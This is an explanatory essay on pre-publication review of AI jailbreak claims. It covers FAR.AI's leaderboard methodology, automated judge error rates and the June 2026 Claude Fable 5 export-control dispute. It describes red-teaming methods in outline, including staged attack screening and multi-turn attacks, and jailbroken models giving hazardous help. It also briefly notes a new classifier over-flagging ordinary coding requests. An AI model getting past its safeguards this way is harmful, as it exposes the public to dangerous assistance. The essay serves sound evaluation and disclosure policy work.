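# Should AI companies review claims that their models can be jailbroken before the claims are published?

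## What a jailbreak status claim says, and five degrees of review

Companies that offer AI models to the public, called *providers* here, try to stop those models from giving dangerous help, such as instructions for a nerve agent or working code for a cyberattack. *Evaluators* are people outside the provider who test how well these protections hold and publish the results, whether in a long technical report or a screenshot on social media. Governments and criminals may act on the results, so the provider may want to see them first. It could ask for anything from a day's warning to a right to stop publication.

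The protections are called *safeguards*. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that has tested leading models since November 2023, describes the usual kinds in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025): training that teaches a model to refuse, monitors that catch harmful output before the user sees it, and bans on malicious users. The glossary in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) covers only protections around a model, such as filters and monitors, whereas Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also counts the model's own safety training. The wider sense suits public claims better because most readers care more about whether the dangerous answer came out than about which layer failed.

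A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks work on one request and fail on the next. A *universal jailbreak* works on many different harmful requests, which makes it far more useful to an attacker who needs a long series of answers. Definitions differ on how many requests it must work on. UK AISI refers to a range of malicious requests. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, allows that range to include unrelated subjects. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, sets the threshold at more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain. An attack that succeeds on 60 per cent of requests about chemical weapons fails that test but could pass a looser one, so "universal" means little unless the evaluator states the success rate.

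### The conditions of a status claim

A *status claim* is a public statement that a named model can or cannot be jailbroken on a given date and under given conditions, or that a known jailbreak no longer works. Without the conditions, the claim is barely informative. For example, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the end of 2025, so "this model can be jailbroken" was true of all of them.

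An invented example of a complete claim is that on 1 March, version 2.1 of the model, used through the public app with default settings, gave usable answers to 80 of 100 requests about biological weapons under one publicly known attack. The claim may become false if any of these details changes.

A jailbreak claim should give both the system's version and a date. UK AISI attacked two leading systems, released six months apart, to get help with biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes and an already public attack to break the older system, but more than seven hours and a new attack to break the newer one. The product's name may not identify the version, because a provider can change the safeguards without changing the name. Anthropic warns that the classifiers (separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses) on its model Claude Fable 5 might change in response to feedback.

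The access route is the way the evaluator reached the model: a public app, a programming interface, downloaded weights, or a special arrangement with the provider. Anyone who holds the weights, the numbers that make up the model, can disable the surrounding monitors and remove the trained refusals for little money. Special arrangements can also give testers extensive access. When UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards, OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, model variants with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of the monitoring models. Such access is a sensible way to find holes quickly, but the hours testers spend with it are a poor estimate of the time an outsider would need.

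Settings can differ even on a single route. OpenAI (2026) noted in a 4 August post on outside cyber evaluations that some tests run with lowered safeguards to measure the underlying capability. Dangerous output in such a test is weak evidence about how the public product behaves.

The risk domain is the kind of harm at issue. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk dated 1 December 2025, Xander Davies of UK AISI reported that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes to jailbreak it for other harmful categories. He attributed the gap to the provider's dedicated investment in a narrow set of requests. UK AISI adds two explanations: a monitoring model may screen for only one category, and a category with few innocent uses is easier to block without hindering legitimate users.

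Two honest claims about one model can therefore seem to contradict each other. A provider's system card, the document it publishes about a model at release, can show strong safeguards, and users can still post toxic output soon afterwards. Davies described this pattern. His numbers need some caution because he called attack time a "pretty rough metric", he did not name the model, and one expert team's hours on a 2025 system are no guide to a current one. Even so, a ratio of thirty to one is hard to explain by rough measurement.

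A jailbreak status claim also depends on the class of attack tested. An evaluator who tries only familiar methods learns only whether those work, and MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, warns that uneven coverage of attack types gives misleading estimates of robustness. UK AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while specialists needed many hours to jailbreak others. Testing only basic attacks would distinguish the two groups but wrongly suggest that the stronger one had no jailbreaks. The length of the interaction also matters. According to CNAS, UK AISI built a jailbreak for single exchanges with Claude Fable 5 within hours but needed days to extend it to longer, multi-step tasks.

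The success threshold sets how good an answer must be to count and how many answers must count. UK AISI wants what it calls a strong universal jailbreak to produce answers with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. It also cautions that a model's compliance does not show that the information is correct or that a novice could use it. A grader produces a *false positive* by counting a useless answer as a successful jailbreak, and a *false negative* by missing a real success.

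OpenAI asks evaluators for much the same details, plus the budget (time, attempts and cost), but its list doesn't include the date.

Negative claims need more care than positive ones because failed attempts, however many, can't prove that a model is secure, whereas one working jailbreak is enough to show that it is vulnerable under the stated conditions. CNAS cites Anthropic as reporting in January 2026 that testers found no universal jailbreaks in more than 1,700 hours, and notes that they still found non-universal ones. "Fixed" is also a negative claim. It means at least that the reported attack no longer works, but readers may easily take it to cover close variants that nobody has tried.

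### Who makes the claims, and who acts on them

Government institutes, nonprofits, security firms, academics and individuals on social media all make status claims, and providers make their own in system cards. Several claims may appear at once. For example, SC Media reported that at least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken GPT-5 after OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025. Davies remarked that someone who reads only social media would think models very easy to break, while someone who reads company papers might think them very hard to break.

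Providers respond to these claims by repairing the flaw, but attackers can read the published claims too. Governments can go further than providers. In June 2026, a US export control directive over a jailbreak of disputed severity led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. Public purchasers may also begin to act on such claims, since *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes making a minimum standard of safeguards a condition of public contracts.

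The case for review rests on the provider's knowledge and its ability to fix the model. The provider knows which version and safeguards a tester was dealing with, so it can spot a test that ran with protections switched off. If the model runs on the provider's own servers, only the provider can fix the flaw, and an early warning shortens the time in which anyone can copy a working attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) sharply criticise providers in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, but they too hold that a powerful jailbreak is unsafe to post openly before a fix. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI support bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report bypasses to the provider, and have drawn a comparison with ordinary software (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*). Supporters can add that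 an uncorrected mistake in a report can do serious damage when a government may restrict a product because of it.

The case against company review begins with a conflict of interest. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that providers like to advertise that their models withstand outside testing, so they have reason to play down successful attacks. (Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for providers and also ranks them publicly.) Confidentiality agreements can bar researchers indefinitely from discussing a flaw, even after the provider has fixed it, which leaves policymakers and the public unable to tell how common such flaws are or how quickly companies fix them. Some capable testers may refuse these terms and not take part, while others may publish everything immediately. Delaying publication can also leave customers trusting the safeguards when an attacker may already have the jailbreak.

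### Details, facts and conclusion

A draft about a jailbreak contains material of three kinds, and those arguments bear on each of them differently.

The *harmful details* are the prompts that work and the dangerous answers they produce. Publishing them can hurt people outside the dispute, and few readers need them to judge the claim. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful outputs under a confidentiality agreement, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period.

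The *facts* are the conditions listed above and the counts. A claim can get these right or wrong, and the provider often has the records needed to check them.

The *conclusion* is the evaluator's judgment about the facts, such as that the safeguards are weak, the repair failed, or the flaw is serious. It includes *severity*, meaning how much real harm a jailbreak makes possible, which is separate from whether the jailbreak works. Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks in July 2026 that scores four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it covers, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. In one of its examples, a jailbroken model finds the software flaw Log4Shell. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then. Today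 it scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw, even though the model does the same thing in both cases. An evaluator and a provider can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about severity.

These categories overlap somewhat. "Universal" sounds like a factual description, but it depends on a threshold that somebody chose. Naming the class of attack helps readers weigh the claim, but it may also help an attacker know where to look.

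### Five degrees of review

*Pre-publication review* is any arrangement under which the provider sees a claim before the public does. It comes in five degrees.

| Degree | What the provider receives | What it may do | Who decides if the two sides disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Word that a claim is coming, and what it concerns | Prepare a repair or a statement | The evaluator |
| Fact-check | The factual statements, or a draft | Point out errors and send evidence | The evaluator, who accepts or rejects each correction |
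| Reply | The claim in its final form | Publish an answer alongside it | Neither side; both texts appear |
| Embargo | The claim, with the details a repair requires | Repair the flaw before publication | The date that the two sides agreed or a rule fixed in advance |
| Approval | The full draft | Stop publication or alter the text | The provider |

Even giving notice requires a way to reach the company. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36 per cent offered no channel for reporting a flaw. Only 18 per cent explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

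A fact-check and an approval can both start with the evaluator emailing a draft to the provider. In a fact-check, the evaluator can reject the provider's corrections and publish anyway, but is responsible for any mistakes in the text. An approval lets the provider block publication. A right of reply gives the provider no control over the evaluator's wording, but lets it dispute the conclusion in front of the same readers.

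The embargo comes from *coordinated disclosure*, the practice in software security of telling the maker first and publishing after a fix or a deadline. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the older norm as a limited silence of a few months, during which the researcher could still warn other affected parties in private. An embargo needs an end date, because if publication waits until the provider is satisfied, the embargo becomes an approval.

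OpenAI gives a clear example of approval in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which states that the company will "review and approve" publications from the outside assessments it arranges, to ensure confidentiality and factual accuracy. One contract excerpt requires the evaluator to obtain written approval before any publication. Another exempts non-commercial research from the confidentiality duty to the extent that the results come from a publicly available version, so under those terms the approval power applies mainly to tests of unreleased models. Approval could also come from a government. CNAS wants a standing US government process that would, among other tasks, authorise public disclosure of jailbreaks.

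Different parts of a draft can get different degrees of review. A provider could have the right to approve working prompts, fact-check the version number, and only reply to the conclusion. OpenAI says its own review is for confidentiality and accuracy, which concern only details and facts. But its contractual right of written approval covers the whole publication, so withholding approval over a disputed fact also holds back the conclusion.

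## How jailbreak claims go wrong, and which errors a provider can correct

Letting a provider check the facts in a draft helps most when it can spot mistakes that the evaluator and outside readers would miss. These are mainly mistakes about which model version and filters were running on the company's servers. Anyone qualified who can see the method and the responses can spot most other mistakes.

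The AI Security Leaderboard, which the nonprofit FAR.AI launched on 29 July 2026, is a good case study because FAR.AI published its method in detail, along with its grading error rates. It also gave companies the unredacted report before release so they could correct factual errors.

### FAR.AI's test and its results

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, started with 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half ask for technical content that is dangerous whatever the motive, and the other half openly state a harmful aim. The team then combined 67 known techniques into 1,500 attacks. It drew 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500.

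Running every attack on every request would have meant 540,000 responses per model, so the team screened the attacks in three stages. It first tried each attack on eight requests in a domain and kept those that worked on at least four. It then tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, again keeping those that worked on at least half. Finally, it tried the attacks that were left on all 72 requests in the domain, and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak for that model in that domain if it worked on at least 75 per cent of them.

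FAR.AI counted successful attacks using three automated *judges*, AI models that read a response and assess whether the attack worked. All three ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One scored how fully the response complied, another whether it addressed the actual request, and the third how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An attack counted as successful only if, on a scale from 0 to 1, the response scored at least 0.75 from each of the first two judges and at least 0.5 from the third.

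| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

For Grok and Gemini, the cost is what FAR.AI spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. But an attacker needs only one, and many of the successful attacks may be near copies of each other, so Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would spend to find a first one, allowing for duplicates. For Grok in cyber, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24, while the second method gives $206. The order of the models is the same either way. Timm and colleagues advise reading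 attackers' costs as a comparison between models, because the figures assume access to FAR.AI's own tools.

### Requests the provider may not mean to block

A harmful-sounding request can have a harmless answer, and a provider may deliberately allow some answers that an evaluator would count as failures. The data company Scale AI acknowledged on its now-retired *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard that the definition of harm depends on what a product is for and is likely to differ between companies.

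Evaluators can reduce this problem without asking the provider. In Scale AI's *Fortress*, a later benchmark, experts based the harmful requests on US and international law and paired each with a harmless one, so a model can't score well overall by refusing everything. FAR.AI had pairs of outside experts review the technical half of its requests. The experts mostly agreed, but less so on chemistry and explosives, where the same procedures can have industrial or educational uses.

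FAR.AI also asked the four models whether each request was harmful, and counted a blocked question as a "harmful" answer. Only one of the 1,440 answers was "safe", but this is less reassuring because some of the models block many questions.

A provider can help here by stating its intended policy. In the Claude Fable 5 dispute, for example, the security researcher Katie Moussouris described the contested behaviour as "the model working as intended" (Atlantic article, quoted in Willison 2026). A stated policy can show that the company meant to allow an answer, but the answer may still be dangerous. The policy is more convincing as evidence if the company wrote it down before the test.

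### Versions, settings and filters

A single setting can change a result by more than the usual gap between two models. The network equipment company Cisco tested 15 models whose weights are not public, with both single prompts and longer conversations. Attacks over several turns succeeded 88 per cent of the time on Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off. Turning it on cut the rate by more than 40 percentage points, as Help Net Security reported in *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Conversation length mattered about as much. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026), the success rate rose by 55 points for Gemini 3 Pro when attackers had several turns instead of one, but fell by 35 points for Amazon's Nova Lite.

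The evaluator chooses these settings and can report them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the AAIMES Network, an international network of government AI institutes, recommends reporting the model version, its settings, the judge and the extent of human checking. Few reports include all of this. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined more than 100,000 published results from AI evaluations of all kinds. For 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model and measure, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Developers have better information about their own models, but where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, developers never supplied the settings, while outsiders did so 16.6 per cent of the time.

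FAR.AI stated its settings, which differed slightly between models. It screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning, and Grok and Gemini at high. Timm and colleagues note that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. The difference should therefore have made Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol easier to jailbreak, so it can't explain why they were the hardest. The team also tested Gemini about two weeks before the other three.

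Outside evaluators cannot see whether a provider changed its filters during a test. FAR.AI's test dates narrow down which version was tested but do not prove it. If a company repaired a filter on a Wednesday, half the week's results would describe a version that had been replaced. The company would know this from its release records.

Providers also have filter logs that testers can't see. Timm and colleagues sent the 360 requests to each model without any attack and recorded how many the programming interface rejected before the model produced anything. It rejected every request to Claude Fable 5, but for Gemini it rejected nearly all the biological requests and almost none of the others. The tester sees that a request was blocked but not why. The cause might be the filter that every user faces, a temporary fault, or a restriction on an account that had just sent hundreds of requests about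 weapons. An account restriction would make the model look safer than it is for a new user, and only the provider could tell whether one had been applied.

### Judges that count too many jailbreaks, or too few

Early jailbreak studies often had no real judge. They counted an attack as successful whenever the response did not begin with a stock refusal phrase (Mu, 2026, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*). *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives an example of this going wrong. A model asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent instead warned parents to keep it away from them. The method recorded a jailbreak because the warning contained no recognised refusal phrase.

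Souly and colleagues released the benchmark StrongREJECT in 2024 to address a subtler version of the same error, in which a model sounds willing but gives nothing useful. Its judge scores refusals as zero and rates other responses on how specific and convincing they are.

Judges have remained unreliable since then. When Davis and colleagues changed only the AI model acting as judge and kept its instructions the same, the reported success rate of one attack ranged from 6 to 88 per cent. All three judge models were small, so stronger ones may disagree less. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks spread over several turns, also reports a gap of about 30 per cent between two recent judges on the same models. Another judge in that study marked many harmless answers as unsafe.

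Mu compared six judging methods on two sets of responses that people had already labelled. The best, JADES, splits a request into weighted parts and scores the answer to each. It wrongly counted 5.8 per cent of the failed attacks in one set as jailbreaks, and 3.9 per cent in the other. StrongREJECT came second. The judge from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, gives a single overall verdict. It was right about 85.5 per cent of the responses in the harder set, but about 35 per cent of the responses it counted as jailbreaks were failures. Its overall accuracy was still high because only 73 of the 330 responses were real jailbreaks, so it could score well just by getting the failures right.

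Mu's ranking warrants some caution because the paper is a single-author preprint and each set of responses came from a team that had built one of the six methods. Davis and colleagues also found StrongREJECT less reliable; its scores for refusals were about 0.3 too high on average. They used smaller judge models, which may explain some of the disagreement.

FAR.AI's judges make the opposite mistake. A response has to satisfy all three to count as a jailbreak, so they pass few failed attacks but reject many real jailbreaks. Five members of FAR.AI's own testing team labelled 600 responses by hand, and the judges agreed with them on 89.0 per cent. The judges passed 8 of the 354 failed attacks (a false positive rate of 2.3 per cent) and rejected 58 of the 246 real jailbreaks (a false negative rate of 23.6 per cent).

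Those figures include corrections from a second round of labelling, which covered only the 84 responses where the judges and the human labellers had disagreed. Reviewers rechecked these without knowing either verdict and changed 18 of the human labels. This was a fair way to catch the labellers' mistakes, but it could only raise the agreement rate, which had been 86.0 per cent. Nobody rechecked the 516 responses where the judges and the labellers had agreed, though both might have been wrong.

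A bigger limitation is that all 246 real jailbreaks among the 600 responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.3, the predecessor of the Grok model on the leaderboard. The sample also included 200 responses from older Claude and GPT models, but none was a real jailbreak after the second round. FAR.AI therefore has no measured false negative rate for the two companies at the top of its ranking. Timm and colleagues argue that judging errors don't affect the comparison between models. Their data support this for Gemini and Grok 4.3, where the judges missed 24.7 and 23.0 per cent of real jailbreaks, but can't show whether it holds for Claude and GPT.

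The judges also didn't check whether the dangerous answers were correct. Nikolić and colleagues (2025) had found that a jailbreak can make a model's answers worse, which they called the "jailbreak tax". Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this effect disappears as models become more capable, but they acknowledge that their test did not measure accuracy.

A provider with access to the responses could find both false positives and false negatives in the judging, though it has a commercial reason to report only the false positives. Another evaluator or a government institute could relabel the same responses instead. Readers usually can't, because publishing the full set would spread the harmful details.

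### What the 75 per cent threshold hides

The AAIMES Network recommends that almost every evaluation give a *confidence interval*, the range of scores to expect on similar questions. In its example, a model that gets 83 out of 100 questions right has a range of 74 to 89 per cent. An attack that works on 54 of 72 requests just reaches FAR.AI's threshold of 75 per cent, but its success rate on similar requests could plausibly be anywhere from 64 to 84 per cent. Some of the 448 universal jailbreaks on Grok probably passed by luck, and some attacks that narrowly failed would pass on another set of requests. The exact counts are therefore uncertain. The gap between the two pairs of models is reliable, because the order of the models did not change when Timm and colleagues moved the threshold between 60 and 90 per cent.

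Judging errors make the threshold harder to reach than it appears. In biology, the judges missed 33 per cent of real jailbreaks. At that rate, an attack that worked on every request would score about 67 per cent on average and would usually fail to qualify. These misses could partly explain why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in biology on any of the four models.

The judges' missed successes probably don't fully explain the zeros in biology. The same arithmetic gives 73 per cent in explosives, also below the threshold, yet the team found universal jailbreaks there on both Grok and Gemini, so the judges must miss fewer successes for some attacks than for others. Expert-chosen attacks also produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on the older Grok 4.3. All four companies blocked at least four fifths of the plain biological requests, which suggests that they had working filters. The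 zeros in biology are still weaker evidence of good safeguards than the zeros in cyber, where the judges missed only 11.4 per cent of successes.

### From "none found" to "secure"

None of FAR.AI's attacks on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, so it could not calculate spending per success and used a statistical rule instead. If 1,000 randomly chosen attacks all fail, one can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in every 1,000 attacks of that kind would succeed. An attacker picking at random should then expect to try at least 333 before one works. Timm and colleagues used the price of testing each attack to convert a limit of this kind into dollars, and got $14,200.

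"More than $14,000" is therefore a lower limit set largely by the size of the search. A longer search that also found nothing would have given a higher figure for the same model. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same $14,200 entry in biology, but costs of a few hundred dollars in other domains. The true cost for Claude or GPT could be far higher, or there might be no universal jailbreak among the attacks FAR.AI could have drawn.

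The limit also applies only to attackers who search the way FAR.AI did. The team left out methods that keep adjusting an attack based on the model's responses, because these cost too much to run at scale. Timm and colleagues say such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, so the omission matters most for the two models that passed. UK AISI did jailbreak Claude Fable 5, although the safeguards may have differed from those FAR.AI tested. The safety startup Gray Swan has since found that protections against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

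FAR.AI knew the limits of its result. Its announcement states that finding nothing "is not a certificate of safety". But some of its publicity went further than the technical report:

- The press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), claims that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "did not fail once". In the control test with no attack, FAR.AI's judges recorded GPT-5.6 Sol as complying with one of the cyber requests.
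- The same release describes the 448 jailbreaks on Grok as "distinct". The technical report warns that a raw total does not separate distinct jailbreaks from minor variants.
- The announcement claims that $58 was enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every domain. In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that passes the threshold in at least one domain, and none passed in biology.

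Anyone who compares the documents can find these discrepancies, but the companies involved would not have been equally keen to point them out. SpaceXAI had a reason to object to the claims about Grok, while Anthropic and OpenAI benefited from the first of those claims.

### Which errors need the provider

Only three kinds of error in this chain require the provider's private knowledge to correct: those about changes on its servers, the causes of blocked requests, and unpublished policy. The provider can share that knowledge by answering specific questions, such as which version was running on a given day, without having control over the text.

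Whether a correction can wait until after publication depends on who might act on the claim in the meantime. A reader who is comparing models loses little if the correction comes a week late. But if a government acts on the claim at once, as happened with Claude Fable 5, the company can't recover its lost days on the market even if the claim is later corrected. An error that makes a model look safer than it is can also do harm before it is corrected.

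| Error | Who can detect it | Is private provider knowledge needed? | Would a correction after publication do as well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider never meant to block the request | The provider; outside experts can judge the danger | Yes, if the intended policy is unpublished | Usually, since readers can weigh the policy against the claim |
| The safeguards changed during the test, or the report names the wrong version | The provider; sometimes the evaluator | Yes, for server-side versions | No, if a government or large customer may act at once |
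| A fault or an account restriction blocked the requests | The provider; the evaluator may suspect it after trying a second account | Yes, filter and account logs | Partly; customers may trust the safeguards too much until then |
| The report omits or misstates a setting the tester chose | The evaluator, from its own records | No | Usually |
| The judge counts failed attacks as jailbreaks | Anyone qualified who can see the responses | No | Yes for a few cases in a large test; no if the whole claim rests on them |
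| The judge misses real jailbreaks | Anyone qualified who can see the responses | No | Partly; the model looks too safe until then |
| The result depends on the threshold or on a small sample | Any reader, if the report gives the counts | No | Yes |
| "None found" becomes "secure" | Any careful reader | No | Mostly, though fewer people may see the correction than the headline |
| Publicity contradicts the technical report | Anyone who reads both | No | Mostly, for the same reason |

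## The Claude Fable 5 dispute of June 2026

The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its public release. By then, two claims that the model could be jailbroken were circulating. A hacker had posted one on social media, and Anthropic disputed it in the press. The government acted on the other, which Amazon researchers had made in an unpublished report and Amazon's chief executive had reportedly raised with a member of the cabinet.

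### The release and the public claim

Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work, while Fable 5 was for everyone. When Fable's classifiers detected a risky request about hacking or biology, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own staff, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, though the company thought somebody eventually would.

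Shortly after the release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots on X and announced that Fable 5 was "liberated". The hacker said that prompts using several AI agents had drawn out useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic rejected the claim in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company said that Fable had not produced some of the outputs, and that the others contained only general information from public sources. The hacker had got past the model's conversational refusals, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not defeated the separate classifiers.

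Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so a screenshot of a Fable session could show the older model's answer. Anthropic's records should show which model produced the outputs, but readers had to rely on the company's word.

The argument about refusals is weaker because it depends on how "jailbreak" is defined. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and also give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon, a definition that includes severity. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) used the word more broadly. It listed trained refusals among Fable's defences and called the jailbreaks reported so far "minor". If Anthropic had been able to edit the hacker's post, it might have removed the word "jailbreak", which it later used in this broader sense itself.

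### How Amazon's report reached the government

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate a flaw in Claude. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a way round Fable's safeguards to get information that could help a cyberattack, and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading companies' models.

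Other accounts differ. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes an urgent call in which Amazon shared a report of a national security threat, and says at least five other companies also called officials. *The Once and Future Fable 3*, a commentary on the dispute, cites a Financial Times report that Jassy discussed only broad concerns about AI. It also relays an anonymous source's claim that the White House had asked Amazon to test the model. Kahn (2026) noted in *'Fix this code'* that, as of 15 June, it was still unclear why Amazon had run the tests or when it first contacted Anthropic.

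Amazon has said very little publicly. When the Washington Examiner asked about the tests, the company did not confirm them (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026). Amazon's spokesman said only that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks", and that the company does not share the details. The statement is consistent with the account that the White House asked first, but also with the other accounts.

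The Commerce Department, which issued the order, denies that it relied on Jassy's word. Representative Pramila Jayapal later questioned a Commerce official named Kessler, who would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global. He said the department had relied on its own evaluation of the risks.

### The order of 12 June

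Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, anywhere in the world. US export rules treat access by a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, phoned Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

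Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), but he cited laws on technology that a foreign military's intelligence services could use. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls this odd because one of the rules he cited concerns users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, whereas the order applied to foreigners of every nationality. Lutnick also did not explain which military uses the models made possible, so Anthropic had no written finding to correct.

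Anthropic and the administration disagree about much of what happened before the letter arrived. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's version on X, and the Miami Herald and Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported it. Anthropic published its own statement. Most of the other details come from unnamed people who spoke to Axios, some of them for *They screwed us* (2026).

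| Point in dispute | The administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| The release | Anthropic knew that a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway | The government had explicitly approved the release |
| The warning | Officials spent hours early on 12 June trying to get the company to withdraw the model | The government phoned at 1 p.m., set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat |
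| The evidence | A "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had come forward with a jailbreak | The government gave only "verbal evidence" of a potential narrow jailbreak |
| The response | Amodei said that the jailbreak was not a serious risk and refused to fix it | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue |
| The danger | Other models are not national security threats because they fall short of Mythos | Other public models can find the same software flaws without a jailbreak |

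Anthropic's complaint about verbal evidence concerned only what the government had provided. In the same statement, the company said it had reviewed a written report that it believed was the basis of the order. Anthropic could therefore argue about the substance, and it did so with officials on the Friday, but did not change their minds.

CNAS gave a third description on 26 June, writing that Commerce issued the order when Anthropic "did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model". This is accurate, but it fits both a company that refused to act and a company that had 90 minutes to act. The eventual repair involved training a new classifier, which could hardly be done in one afternoon. Disabling the model was possible, though, since Anthropic did it within five hours of the letter. *The Once and Future Fable 3* dismisses the jailbreak claim entirely, but still argues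 that Anthropic should have taken the model down when the government asked and disputed the request afterwards.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. The administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off this access without any such threat. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency controls even before Fable's release. *The Once and Future Fable 3* describes the Chinese access as a separate and older matter. If that access did influence officials, a perfect correction of Amazon's report might not have prevented the order.

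### Repair and return

By Sunday 14 June, senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington, but the first round of talks ended two days later without agreement. The government also ran its own tests. Axios' official said that these began once it became apparent that the issue needed attention, so it is unclear whether anyone had reproduced Amazon's result before Lutnick sent his letter. If the official and Kessler are right, the government did check the claim at some point, but neither described a test that it had completed by 12 June.

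On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and customers got the model back the next day. Lutnick wrote that his office had "worked closely with Anthropic to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic says that its new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but that figure does not cover variants of it. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

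### Who checked Amazon's claim

Anthropic itself ran the most detailed comparison. It gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models that Anthropic tried could do this too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work.

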